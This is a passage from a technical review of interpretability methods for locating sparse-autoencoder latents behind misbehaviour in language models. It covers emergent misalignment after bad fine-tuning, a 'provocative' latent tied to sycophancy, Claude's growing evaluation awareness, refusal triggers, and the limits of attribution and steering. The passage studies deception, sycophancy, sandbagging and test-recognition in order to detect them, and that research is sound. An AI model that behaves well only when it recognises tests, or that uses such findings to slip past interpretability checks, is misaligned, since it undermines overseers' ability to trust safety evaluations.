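Arditi and Chen were surprised to find that most of their ten Llama latents also rose after training on *good* medical advice, though less than after training on bad advice. They suggest, with very low confidence, that the original chat model suppresses these latents so strongly that any fine-tuning brings them back a little.

The choice of "before" model affects which latents rank highest. Suppose a latent rises by 0.30 after training on bad advice and by 0.25 after training on good advice. It may rank near the top when the bad-advice model is compared with the original model, but the difference is only 0.05 when the comparison is with the good-advice model, because most of the rise comes from fine-tuning in general.

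In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used the second comparison throughout. They fine-tuned four open models on good and on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law and computer security, then compared the two versions on the same 44 prompts. Models trained on good answers almost never gave misaligned replies, while those trained on harmful answers did so at rates between 17% and 35%.

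The team took the 200 latents with the largest increase in each field and classified them by hand. Most had nothing to do with alignment and responded to particular tokens or to the layout of a conversation. Among the rest, the same groups appeared in all four models: jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay. Latents for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity had become less active, which agrees with OpenAI's findings. The team picked between 25 and 39 latents per model on the strength of their labels, and steered the well-behaved versions with them:

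| Model | Latents picked | Latents that caused misalignment | Highest misalignment by steering | Highest misalignment by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 27% |

(The last column gives the highest rate in any of the three fields. The paper's own summary has lower figures for Llama and Qwen, 23% and 25%, which don't match its detailed results.)

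The 62% came from a Gemma 3 latent for attempts to jailbreak an assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode, much like the toxic persona in GPT-4o. Three of the four effective Llama latents were also on Arditi and Chen's list. The two teams used the same dictionary for Llama, but they ranked the latents differently and compared different models, so the agreement is still meaningful.

Only about one in five of the hand-picked latents caused any misalignment. As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered three of the models with 50 latents each, drawn at random from the same top 200. The best misalignment rate for these averaged between 0.06% and 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the hand-picked latents. A latent's rank did not correlate with how well it steered the model.

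In these models, then, knowing that a latent is in the top 200 tells us very little about its effect, and much of the selection was based on labels. The control shows that choosing by label is better than choosing at random from the top 200, but it doesn't show that the ranking was needed. One could test that by steering with latents that have similar labels but whose activity hadn't changed. If those worked equally well, searching the labels for "jailbreak" would have been enough to find useful latents without a second model.

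Choosing latents by label can also miss relevant ones whose labels don't look relevant, and Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that they may have done so. By steering with all 1,000 of its candidates, OpenAI's team found that a latent for understatement has some effect. Vetter and colleagues would probably have passed over a latent with that label.

The reverse test worked better. In models trained on bad medical advice, the team amplified latents that the training had made less active. Amplifying one for safety warnings reduced Qwen's rate of misaligned replies from 21% to 2.5%, and amplifying one for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced Gemma 2's from 27.5% to 1.3%. A latent related to the assistant's role reduced Llama's from 23% to 1.7%. Misalignment was harder to reduce in models trained on bad security advice. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the latents best at causing misalignment also weren't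 reliable for removing it, so searching for latents that cause misalignment may not find the best ones for correcting it.

A persona latent can become more active without much coherent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated each of 23 effective latents, then fine-tuned the models on the top 1,000 for each. The targeted latent became more active in 21 of the 23 cases. But after training on human-written documents of this kind, the models mostly became incoherent, and no more than 4.6% of their replies were misaligned. In GPT-4o, a rise in latent activity did precede misaligned behaviour as the share of bad data grew, but a developer who saw such a rise would still have to find out whether it signalled misalignment.

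The fine-tuning method may also affect the comparison. Vetter and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), LoRA moved Qwen2.5 models towards a misalignment-persona direction, while training all the weights moved them away from it. A ranking by increases would presumably miss that direction in the models whose weights were all trained. Wang and colleagues trained all the weights of GPT-4o and saw persona latents rise, so the Qwen2.5 result doesn't hold for every model, but it is another reason to look at both ends of the ranking.

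### Latents that changed during Claude's training

Developers save snapshots of a commercial model during training, so they can compare stages of a real training run instead of studying a model made misaligned for an experiment. Anthropic's safety report for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the *System Card* (2025), was the company's first to include interpretability tests. Some tests compared the model's internal representations at different stages of training, and others suppressed representations of evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that a conversation is a test.

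According to Hua's summary in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Claude became increasingly aware of evaluations over the course of post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Latents related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, also became active more often. Anthropic's researchers steered with these latents and with directions taken from contrasting statements, for example that a scenario was real or that it was fictional. With this steering, they could make Claude say less often that it thought it was in a test.

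Unlike a toxic persona, recognising a test isn't harmful in itself, but a model that behaves well because it recognises tests would make every behavioural safety score look better than it should. Anthropic therefore examined the effects of suppression in scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave and in longer simulated conversations. Fewer remarks about testing don't prove that Claude had stopped recognising the tests, since steering might only have stopped it from mentioning them.

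By 2026, Anthropic was also choosing latents in other ways. *White-Box Interpretability*, a page of third-party notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE trained on a snapshot from post-training, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic used gradient attribution to identify the causally important latents, which included ones for strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion and guilt over wrongdoing. *Section 4b*, from the same notes, describes an automated system that sampled text from post-training at intervals and tracked latents for reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. The researchers chose these concepts first and followed them through training, whereas a model diff starts from a change and then looks for the concept involved.

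### Unknown behaviours and longer training

Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively straightforward. They already knew about the misbehaviour, a grader could recognise it easily, and they had a set of prompts that produced it. A developer checking a new model would have none of these advantages. However, the team found that a variant using only the fine-tuning data still ranked the four strongest latents in the top 100.

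The training was also brief and narrow, so a change of persona was probably among the largest changes in the model. Full post-training alters tone, formatting, refusals and many skills together, and a latent related to a hidden aim would have to stand out among all these changes. Even after the narrow fine-tuning by Vetter and colleagues, most of the top 200 latents were irrelevant. A latent can also become much more active without having a large effect on the output, which is why Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, use attribution instead.

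Longer training also creates a problem for the dictionary. Wang and colleagues could use one dictionary for both models because they expected the representations to stay much the same. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found that activations before and after fine-tuning were very similar in direction, but that the latents of a dictionary trained on the base model diverged significantly. This may be partly because a small change in an activation can move a latent across its threshold and switch it on or off. Some changes in a ranking could therefore come from latents that were close to their thresholds, even if what the model represents changed little.

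A fixed dictionary also can't show a concept that the model first learned during the training being studied, because it has no latent for that concept. Wang and colleagues and Vetter and colleagues both suggest crosscoders for such cases. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that learns a single dictionary from the activations of two models, so it can include latents that only one of them uses.

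Model diffing needs a second model in which the behaviour is absent or weaker. Developers normally have one, but outsiders may have access only to the finished product. If a model acquired a disposition in pre-training and later training left it unchanged, comparing the base model with the assistant would show no difference. The toxic-persona latent was already in the dictionary of GPT-4o's base model, and it showed up in the comparison only because training on bad advice had made it more active.

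## Tracing a behaviour back from the output by attribution

Attribution needs only one model. The researcher takes a reply that shows the behaviour and works backwards through the network to estimate how much each latent's activity raised the probability of that reply. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used attribution at OpenAI after Wang and colleagues had ranked GPT-4o's latents by how much their activity rose.

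### From ablation to a formula

The thing to estimate is the effect of removing a latent. Suppose a model has answered a prompt with a completion $C$. Let $L$ be the loss on that completion, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so a higher loss means a less likely completion. Let $a$ be the activation at a middle layer on one token of the prompt, and $d$ a latent's decoder direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product $a \cdot d$, called the projection, measures how far the activation extends along that direction. In mean ablation, the researcher replaces the projection with its average over a large sample of prompts, $\bar{a} \cdot d$, and measures the change in loss:

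$$\Delta L = L(\text{projection at } \bar{a}\cdot d) - L(\text{projection at } a \cdot d)$$

If $\Delta L$ is positive, the completion became less likely without the latent, so the latent had been supporting it.

Measuring this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every latent on every token. A first-order Taylor expansion avoids those runs by treating the loss as a straight line near the current activation, so that the change in loss is the slope times the size of the step. The slope along the latent's direction is $g \cdot d$, where $g$ is the gradient, a list of the slopes of $L$ with respect to each number in $a$. The step is $(\bar{a} - a)\cdot d$. Multiplying them gives

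$$\Delta L \;\approx\; (g \cdot d)\,\big((\bar{a}-a)\cdot d\big) \;=\; -(g\cdot d)\,\big((a-\bar{a})\cdot d\big) \;=\; \delta$$

and $\delta$ is the latent's attribution. It is high when $g \cdot d$ is strongly negative, meaning that more of the latent would make the completion more likely, and the projection is also well above average on this token.

The method takes little compute because the gradient $g$ doesn't depend on the latent. One backward pass, the same computation that training uses, gives $g$ for every token of the prompt. After that, each latent needs only two dot products per token, and matrix multiplication can compute these for the whole dictionary. Dupre la Tour and Mossing then average $\delta$ over the tokens of the prompt.

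Their formula leaves out the encoder, so a latent can get a nonzero score on a token where the encoder has it switched off, if the activation extends along the latent's decoder direction. Two latents with nearly the same decoder direction also get nearly the same score, so a list of top latents may contain several versions of the same latent. Anthropic's researchers used a slightly different formula on Claude 3 Sonnet, which replaces the projection above average with the latent's own strength. This compares the latent with zero instead of its average, so latents that are off always score zero.

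### Three latents, three rankings

Take three latents on a single token, P, Q and R, with these made-up values:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the loss, $g \cdot d$ | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.01 |
| Projection above average, $(a-\bar{a})\cdot d$ | 2.0 | 0.1 | 6.0 |
| Attribution, $\delta$ | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Attribution on a contrasting completion | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Difference | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

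Sorting by activity puts R first, although R has almost no influence on this completion. Sorting by gradient puts Q first. Q would have a strong effect if it were active, but it is barely above its average here. Sorting by attribution puts P first. P's score of 0.60 predicts that removing it would cut the completion's probability to about 55% of its original value, since $e^{-0.6} \approx 0.55$.

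Dupre la Tour and Mossing say that the gradient better identifies which latents *could* produce a completion, which is useful for steering, while attribution better identifies which latents *did* produce it.

P's high score may still have little to do with the behaviour. If P activates on questions about money, it will raise the probability of any reply about money, honest or dishonest. To correct for this, the researcher takes a second completion $C'$ that the model wrote for the same prompt but that doesn't show the behaviour, computes each latent's attribution for both completions, and subtracts the score for $C'$ from the original score. In the table, P loses almost all of its score and Q now ranks first.

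The prompt is the same for both completions, so the projections are too, and only the gradients differ. With $g'$ for the gradient on $C'$, the difference is

$$\delta - \delta' = -\big((g-g')\cdot d\big)\,\big((a-\bar{a})\cdot d\big)$$

The slopes for the two completions were −0.3 and −0.275 for P, and −0.9 and −0.1 for Q. A latent ranks high on this score, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing call Δ-attribution, only if it is above its average in the prompt and favours one completion over the other. A latent that becomes active only after the reply begins gets no credit, because the average covers only the prompt's tokens.

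### Sacramento and Albany

Anthropic's researchers could check the estimate against real ablations, because removing every active latent in turn is feasible on a short prompt. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet the unfinished sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The output to explain was the difference between the model's scores for "Sacramento", the right answer, and "Albany", its next most likely capital.

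The five latents with the largest ablation effects responded to Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers (Bryant's team). The same five had the highest attribution, in a different order. Eight of the ten latents with the highest attribution were also in the top ten by ablation, compared with three of the ten most active latents. The Lakers latent ranked 70th by activity on the prompt and the California latent 97th, so a person reading a list sorted by activity would probably have stopped before reaching either.

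When the researchers instead asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team (Boston), the latents for Bryant and the Lakers still ranked highest, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. Attribution was evidently not just returning every latent connected with the subject.

The correlation of about 0.8 between attribution and ablation comes from only two prompts, this one and one about a man who wants to be alone, and the researchers themselves call the basketball example somewhat cherry-picked. With other baseline tokens in place of "Albany", both attribution and ablation could bring up latents for trivia questions or for places in general. The researchers suspected that these latents make the model name a city rather than continue the sentence some other way. The estimate wasn't wrong in those cases, because the new baseline had changed the question from "why this capital?"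 to something closer to "why a capital?".

### One latent behind two kinds of misbehaviour

Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied Δ-attribution to two models that misbehaved only some of the time. They had fine-tuned the first on inaccurate health information, and it showed emergent misalignment. They collected 35 pairs of its completions, each with one misaligned and one aligned completion to the same prompt. The second model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, a form of sycophancy, and they collected 148 pairs for it.

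In each case the researchers kept the 100 latents with the highest Δ-attribution. In the first case, many of these looked relevant because the words closest to their decoder directions included "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent", "hypocrisy" and "immoral". The researchers then steered with each latent on the list, turning it down in the misbehaving model to see if the behaviour receded, and up in a separate well-behaved model to see if the behaviour appeared. They repeated this with the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the two models.

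In both cases and both directions, the attribution list contained more latents that changed the behaviour than the activity ranking did, and the average change was larger. The write-up shows this in plots without giving counts, so the size of the difference is hard to judge. The two lists also drew on different information, since attribution used examples of the misbehaviour itself, while the activity ranking only compared two models, which may differ in other ways. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect the activity ranking to do even worse after broader training.

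The same latent came first in both cases. It was also the strongest of all the latents they tested, on either list, at producing both behaviours. Turning it up in a well-behaved model increased misaligned replies by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. (The first figure must be in percentage points, because that model had shown no misalignment to begin with.)

GPT-5 described the web texts that most activate this latent as long political arguments about policy, governance and ideological conflict. The words the latent promotes include "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable", "utterly" and "evil". GPT-5 described the replies the model gives when steered with the latent as provocative and incendiary, often with violent rhetoric. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" latent.

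The latent's role in the sycophantic model is less clear, because telling users that they are right and ranting at them seem like opposite faults. The latent may make any reply more extreme, so that agreement with a doubtful belief becomes emphatic endorsement. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call the overlap surprising and leave it for further work.

### What activity cannot settle

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a more general reason to distrust rankings by activity. Suppose two latents always have the same strength on natural text, and the output depends only on the first latent in one model and only on the second in another. If the two models produce identical outputs on every natural text, every correlation, difference in means and classifier weight is identical too. But steering with the first latent alone changes the output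 in one model and not in the other. No statistic computed from natural text can predict whether the output will change, because the two latents never vary separately in natural text.

The general argument takes one more step. Write the output as a function $F(x)$ of the activation $x$, and choose a direction $z$ at right angles to all the differences between activations that occur. Now define a second function

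$$F_z(x) = F(x) + z\cdot(x - x_1)$$

where $x_1$ is one of the activations that occur. On natural activations the extra term is always zero, so the data can't distinguish $F_z$ from $F$. An intervention that changes the activation by $u$ on average has an effect that differs by $u \cdot z$ between them. Since $z$ can have any length and either sign, the data leave the effect completely open, including its sign, unless $u$ is a combination of the differences that occur in the data. The gradient settles the question for small changes because it measures the slope of the actual model in every direction, whether or not natural text varies that way.

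With unlimited text, activations might vary in every direction, and this argument would no longer apply. Guo and colleagues make no claim about that case. They used small groups of at most eleven prompts that shared an answer and a length. In these groups, more than 99.9% of a typical steering change lay outside the directions that the prompts covered. That is close to inevitable, because eleven points span at most ten directions in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

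Guo and colleagues illustrate the problem with Gemma 2 9B and the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which the model completes with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. A statistical method that scores latents by how well their activity predicts the output had selected 39 latents for such questions. Ablating its top-ranked latent raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the latent it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, although this changed the activation by only a quarter as much. The gradient predicted both changes closely. Guo and colleagues say the example is hand-picked. They chose it after seeing the overall results, using a rule that required attribution to do better, and it was the only case that qualified.

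The broader results come from GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, each with a dictionary at one layer. Guo and colleagues ablated latents one at a time and compared the change in the answer's probability with two predictions. One used the gradient on that prompt, and the other used a linear probe, which extrapolates from the correlation between the latent's activity and the output. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient prediction had the right sign 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the model, and the probe prediction 17% to 35%.

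The probe's result looks worse than guessing because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. Their probe read only the last token of the prompt, and it predicted no effect for any latent that was inactive there. Probes that averaged over all the tokens rarely predicted zero, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases, so the choice of token explains much of the gap but not all of it. The gradient also predicted the signs of effects better than their sizes. Its predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.94 or more in GPT-2 and Llama, but only at about 0.6 in the Gemma models, and for large steering steps they failed in most cases.

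For a search, it matters more whether attribution leads to better choices. Guo and colleagues picked sets of up to ten latents by several rules and ablated each set on prompts they had not used for choosing. They did this for 28 combinations of model and task:

| Attribution compared with | Combinations where attribution's set had the larger effect |
|---|---|
| Correlation with the output | 28 of 28 |
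| Rank test | 28 of 28 |
| Probe weight | 28 of 28 |
| Difference in means | 24 of 28 |
| The statistical method from the "Turkish" example | 23 of 28 |

The last two results are less secure. The advantage over the difference in means was not statistically significant after correcting for five comparisons, and the advantage over the statistical method could be due to the choice of tasks. On Gemma 2 2B, attribution did no better than the difference in means and worse than the statistical method. A larger effect is also not necessarily more useful, since it may come with damage to other abilities.

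*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) also reports larger steering effects for latents chosen by gradient attribution than for those chosen by correlation with a concept. However, it measured the effect as a change in a probe's output and took the gradients from the same probe, which favoured attribution in the comparison.

None of the eleven tasks is close to a safety behaviour. Five test facts: national capitals (asked openly and as multiple choice), national languages, birthplaces and occupations. Two cover antonyms and the last letter of a word. In another, the model continues a pattern of word pairs, and in another it works out which of two people received an object. The last two are addition and subtraction. Every prompt has one short answer that the researchers know beforehand, and they measure only its probability. A flattering or deceptive reply can take thousands of forms, and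 someone has to judge whether it is flattering or deceptive. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on the task, so it also applies to deception, but the 91% to 97% figures might not carry over.

### Refusal and what lies upstream of it

Refusal is a safety behaviour with fairly standard wording, so researchers have tried to trace it back from a single token. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) did this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the "I" that opens "I am sorry". Attribution over the whole dictionary often returned irrelevant latents, because the scores depended entirely on the difference between "I" and the comparison token. Turning the selected latents down also did little to stop the models from refusing. Yeo and colleagues put this down to refusal being spread over many tokens.

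They got better results by first narrowing the dictionary to the ten latents per layer whose decoder directions lay closest to the "refusal direction". This is a single direction in activation space; adding it makes a chat model refuse, and removing it makes the model comply. They found it by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, so the method again relies on an activation contrast and depends on the choice of prompts. The narrowing also excluded latents that pointed in other directions, however much they contributed.

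A short study, *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, also uses the refusal direction, but as the thing to explain. Its authors measured how far the activation at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B's chat version extended along this direction on the last token before the reply. They then computed the gradient of that number with respect to the activations at layer 5, and scored each layer-5 latent by

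$$G = \sum_t h_t \cdot d$$

where $h_t$ is the gradient at token $t$ of the prompt. Using an internal signal as the target avoids having to choose an output token. The score doesn't multiply the gradient by the latent's activity, so it belongs with the ranking that put Q first: it finds latents that could set off a refusal, whether or not they are active.

The study used three prompts close to the border between compliance and refusal, all of which Gemma answered normally. For "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", the top latents had labels about pornographic content, sexual violence, control, pursuit and military operations. Latents for social gestures, farewells and greetings, which favour an innocent reading, were at the opposite end of the ranking. The top latents for a question about testing a new bacterium in the laboratory included death and infectious disease, and those for a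 question about getting a client to pay included scams, secrecy and fakery.

The researchers then steered with several of the top latents, on the prompt's tokens only, usually at the latent's maximum activation. Gemma now refused, and its reasons usually fitted the latent. It declined to write explicit material when steered with the sexual-content latent, and to explain how to scam people when steered with the scam latent. A commenter on the study cautioned against giving these reasons much weight, since models often seem to decide to refuse first and make up a justification afterwards. The latents could still turn compliance into refusal, whatever reasons Gemma gave, and randomly chosen latents had a smaller effect on the refusal signal.

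This is a neat way to find out what a model might mistake for harm. But the evidence comes from three hand-written prompts and a layer the researchers chose arbitrarily, and we can learn little from it about why the model refuses requests that really are harmful. The researchers suspected the method would work less well on those because the refusal signal would already be saturated.

### Saturation

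Saturation is the best-understood failure of attribution. Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and refuses with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $x = 8$ and all of it comes from one latent. The model then refuses 99.97% of the time. Removing the latent would bring $x$ to zero and the probability to 50%, and the loss on the refusal would rise by 0.69. But the curve is almost flat at $x = 8$, with a slope of about −0.0003, so the estimated rise is only 0.003. The latent that causes the refusal would look irrelevant.

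Subtracting the score for the other reply solves the problem in this simple case, because the difference between the two log-probabilities is $x$, which is a straight line. This is another advantage of Δ-attribution, and of using a difference between two tokens as Anthropic's researchers did. But the subtraction only helps with saturation at the output. Models also contain similar curves inside their layers, for example in attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. *AtP* (2024) found that attribution wrongly gave low scores to many components that feed into attention. Recomputing the attention step exactly and using the straight-line estimate only for the rest of the network removed many of these misses.

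Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that such local repairs miss most of the problem. Their calculation keeps the next term of the Taylor expansion. If $u$ is the change in the activation and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the output, the leading error is $\tfrac{1}{2}\,u\cdot Hu$, and comparing it with the estimate gives a reliability score:

$$R = \frac{|u \cdot Hu|}{2\,|g \cdot u|}$$

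The estimate is probably sound when $R$ is near zero, but the error may be as large as the estimate itself when $R$ is near 1. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component under study, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so most of the error comes from how later layers process the change.

Zhang and Wang recommend screening everything with plain attribution, flagging the estimates with a high $R$, and correcting only those. On Llama 3.1 8B, a five-step version of the correction reduced the error by up to 82%. They haven't tested it on SAE latents. The product $Hu$ must also be computed separately for each latent, which would be reasonable for a few hundred candidates but not for two million.

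The accuracy of the plain estimate varies a great deal between models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that it explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects of connections between components, and overstated those effects roughly twofold. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated with measured effects in two models that control robots, and found a correlation of 0.95 in one and 0.09 in the other. Neither study concerned latents in a dictionary, but a researcher could not have told from the attribution scores alone whether the estimates were accurate for their model. Researchers can check this with little compute by ablating a few dozen latents, including some with low scores, and comparing the measured effects with the estimates.

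### The layer and the completion

The choice of layer also affects which latents attribution finds. In the refusal study, latents for scams and disease at layer 5 influenced a signal at layer 15. A search at a late layer might return only latents for refusing and not show what triggered them, while a search at layer 5 might miss the decision to refuse. The backward pass already produces gradients at every earlier layer, so searching several layers takes little extra computation, but each layer needs its own dictionary.

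The model should also have written the completion itself. Dupre la Tour and Mossing advise against computing attribution on text from another model or a researcher, because the aim is to learn what caused a reply and the model never produced this text. The formula still gives every latent a score, but the scores describe what would have made the model more likely to write the text, and a latent for the writer's style could easily get the highest score.

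Attribution is hardest to use on rare behaviour because it starts from a completion that shows the behaviour. If a model deliberately underperforms in one reply out of a thousand, collecting 35 examples requires about 35,000 replies and a grader that can recognise underperformance. If the behaviour never appears in testing, the researcher can only start from an invented completion.

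## Screening candidates by steering

A steering screen increases the activation of each candidate latent in turn and checks whether the model starts to misbehave. It doesn't need an existing example of the behaviour, so it can find latents for behaviours the model has never shown in testing. Attribution can't find these because it needs a reply that shows the behaviour. The screen also tests candidates supplied by labels, contrasts and attribution.

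### Setting the strength

The researcher first measures the usual length of an activation at the chosen layer, $r$. To steer with latent $i$, they replace each activation $a$ with

$$a' = a + \alpha\, r\, \frac{d_i}{|d_i|}$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the push is half as long as a normal activation. Dividing by the length of the decoder direction gives every latent the same push, so that differences in the results come from the directions alone.

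Other teams scale the push differently. Arad and colleagues use a multiple of the strength of the token's most active latent. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one at OpenAI that searched GPT-4o, use multiples of the latent's own maximum in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*. This keeps the push close to the latent's natural activation, but a latent with a maximum of 40 gets 20 times the push of one with a maximum of 2, and may look more effective for that reason alone.

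The steered model answers a fixed set of prompts, and a grader scores each reply for the behaviour and for coherence. The AxBench test uses three grades from 0 to 2: $C$ for the presence of the concept, $I$ for relevance to the instruction and $F$ for fluency. It combines them in a harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

The score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so it is zero if any grade is zero. Grades of 2, 1 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 1.07 but a harmonic mean of 0.46. A latent therefore scores low if steering with it garbles the text, even if the text mentions the concept constantly.

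A single steering strength is enough for the first round but not for the final comparison. In examples from Arad and colleagues, the best strength was 1.6 for a latent that promotes words about crime, 4 for one about profiles and 6 for one about activism. At a strength of 3, the activism latent might look useless, while steering with the crime latent might already produce nonsense. The researcher therefore tries many strengths on each latent that passes the first round and keeps the highest one that stays within a limit on incoherent replies, which OpenAI's team set at 10%. The final score should come from new prompts, because the best of fifteen strengths will look better than it is on the prompts used to choose it.

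### Cost and sample size

Generating one reply per latent to each of OpenAI's 44 prompts means 44,000 replies for 1,000 latents and 92.4 million for a dictionary of 2.1 million. Wang, Hu and colleagues steered small models with 100 latents per dictionary, using six strengths and ten instructions per latent. This took 15 to 23 hours on two GPUs, depending on the model, and cost about $5 in grader fees. At that rate, 1,000 latents would take six to ten days, and 2.1 million would take at least 36 years and cost about $105,000 in fees.

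Limiting the number of replies per latent makes the first round noisy. Suppose the unsteered model gives a bad reply 1% of the time, and 1,000 latents have no effect. With one reply to each of 44 prompts, about ten of these latents will produce three or more bad replies (at least 7%) by chance. False negatives are also common. A latent that causes bad replies 5% of the time has a one-in-ten chance of producing none in 44 attempts. Retesting the latents that pass removes most of the false positives, but it can't recover those the first round wrongly rejected.

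### Controls

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations can disturb its behavior, so the researcher has to compare the candidates with other vectors of equal length. Random directions measure the effect of disturbance alone. Random latents are a stricter control, because an SAE learns directions in which activations vary, and the model may respond more to these than to noise. If a candidate has a larger effect than random directions but not a larger one than random latents, the test hasn't distinguished it from other latents in the dictionary.

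Researchers should subtract the direction as well as add it. If both produce the behaviour, steering is probably breaking a safeguard or disrupting the model, and the effect says little about what the latent represents. Subtracting also finds latents that suppress a behaviour, since turning them down produces it.

The coherence limit rules out latents that produce alarming text only because the model has stopped making sense. Arad and colleagues show this failure with a latent that is active on the word "primary". Moderate steering had no useful effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A grader looking for text about schools would have counted that output as a success.

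The researcher also needs a misbehaving model, because stopping a behaviour there is a different effect from causing it in a well-behaved model. OpenAI's assistant-persona latent would have failed a screen that used only the original GPT-4o.

### What a positive result shows

Suppose a model lies whenever the sum of two latents' strengths, $s_1 + s_2$, exceeds 3. On real prompts where it lies, $s_1$ is 4 and $s_2$ is 0. Setting the second latent to 5 on a prompt the model normally answers honestly will make it lie, and the result will pass every control above. But the second latent plays no part in the model's ordinary lies, so ablating it would leave them unchanged.

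Steering shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, not that the model normally uses it. To test whether it does, the researcher can take prompts where the behaviour occurs without steering, check whether the latent's activation comes near the steering strength, and ablate the latent. If the latent is barely active on those prompts, or if the behaviour survives the ablation, the model doesn't usually produce the behaviour through that latent.

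### Scores from a single token

The output score of Arad and colleagues measures whether a latent promotes the words its decoder direction points to, without generating whole replies. It takes 6 seconds per latent on one GPU, while the full steering test of Wang, Hu and colleagues takes 9 to 14 minutes per latent on two GPUs. Computing the output score for a dictionary of 16,384 latents would take a little over a day on one GPU.

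To test the output score as a filter, Arad and colleagues steered Gemma 2 models with latents sampled from every layer and counted how many of each latent's top 20 words appeared in a 20-token continuation. Without a filter, the average count was 0.5 to 0.6. Dropping latents with output scores below 0.01 removed about 60% of them and raised the average by around 0.4. A cutoff of 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4. Keeping random subsets of the same sizes did not change the average significantly.

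This test and the score count the same words, so some agreement is inevitable. The AxBench results are better evidence because a grader judges whole replies. However, AxBench pairs each concept with a particular latent, so discarding a latent also removes its concept from the average. The filtered score covers only the concepts that SAE steering handles well, while the published scores of competing methods cover all of them. Someone who needs a latent for one particular behaviour may learn from the filter only that their candidate is poor.

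The filter may also be least suitable for safety concepts. Output scores were near zero in the first half of the network and high in the last third, and latents in the middle layers tended to score low on both the input and output measures. Anthropic expected to find the most abstract concepts in those middle layers. A strict cutoff could therefore remove a latent for flattery, because such a latent influences the reply through later layers and doesn't promote a fixed set of words.

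Wang, Hu and colleagues propose a score that doesn't depend on particular words. They call it Δ Token Confidence. It starts from

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_j$$

where $p_1, \dots, p_k$ are the probabilities of the $k$ most likely next tokens. The latent's score is the change in $C_k$ when they amplify it by a factor of 10 after the words "From my experience,". They use $k = 1$, so only the top token counts. If its probability rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the score is −1.10. If it falls to 0.05, the score is +1.79. They select the latents with the largest changes in either direction.

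They report that this improved steering by 52.52% over the output score. The average AxBench scores in the same paper give smaller gains:

| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Δ Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |
| Gain over output score | 41% | 37% | 13% |

The headline figure may be an average of percentage gains over individual dictionaries, which would give a lot of weight to any dictionary with a very low starting score. The comparison also favours the new method. For each dictionary, Wang, Hu and colleagues tried several subsets, some with as few as one latent per direction, and kept the one that steered best. They then used the output score to choose a subset of the same size, which wasn't necessarily the best size for that score. All the scores are low on a scale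 that goes up to 2.

A change in confidence also doesn't show what the model has become more or less confident about. In a safety search, either score could be used to reorder the candidates before a full screen, but a grader still has to read the replies.

### Interpretability as a guide to steering

Screening would take much less work if the latents that are easiest to understand were also the best for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested a version of this idea on 90 dictionaries, covering three models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. For each dictionary, they measured how well automated labels predicted the latents' activity and how well a sample of 100 latents steered the model.

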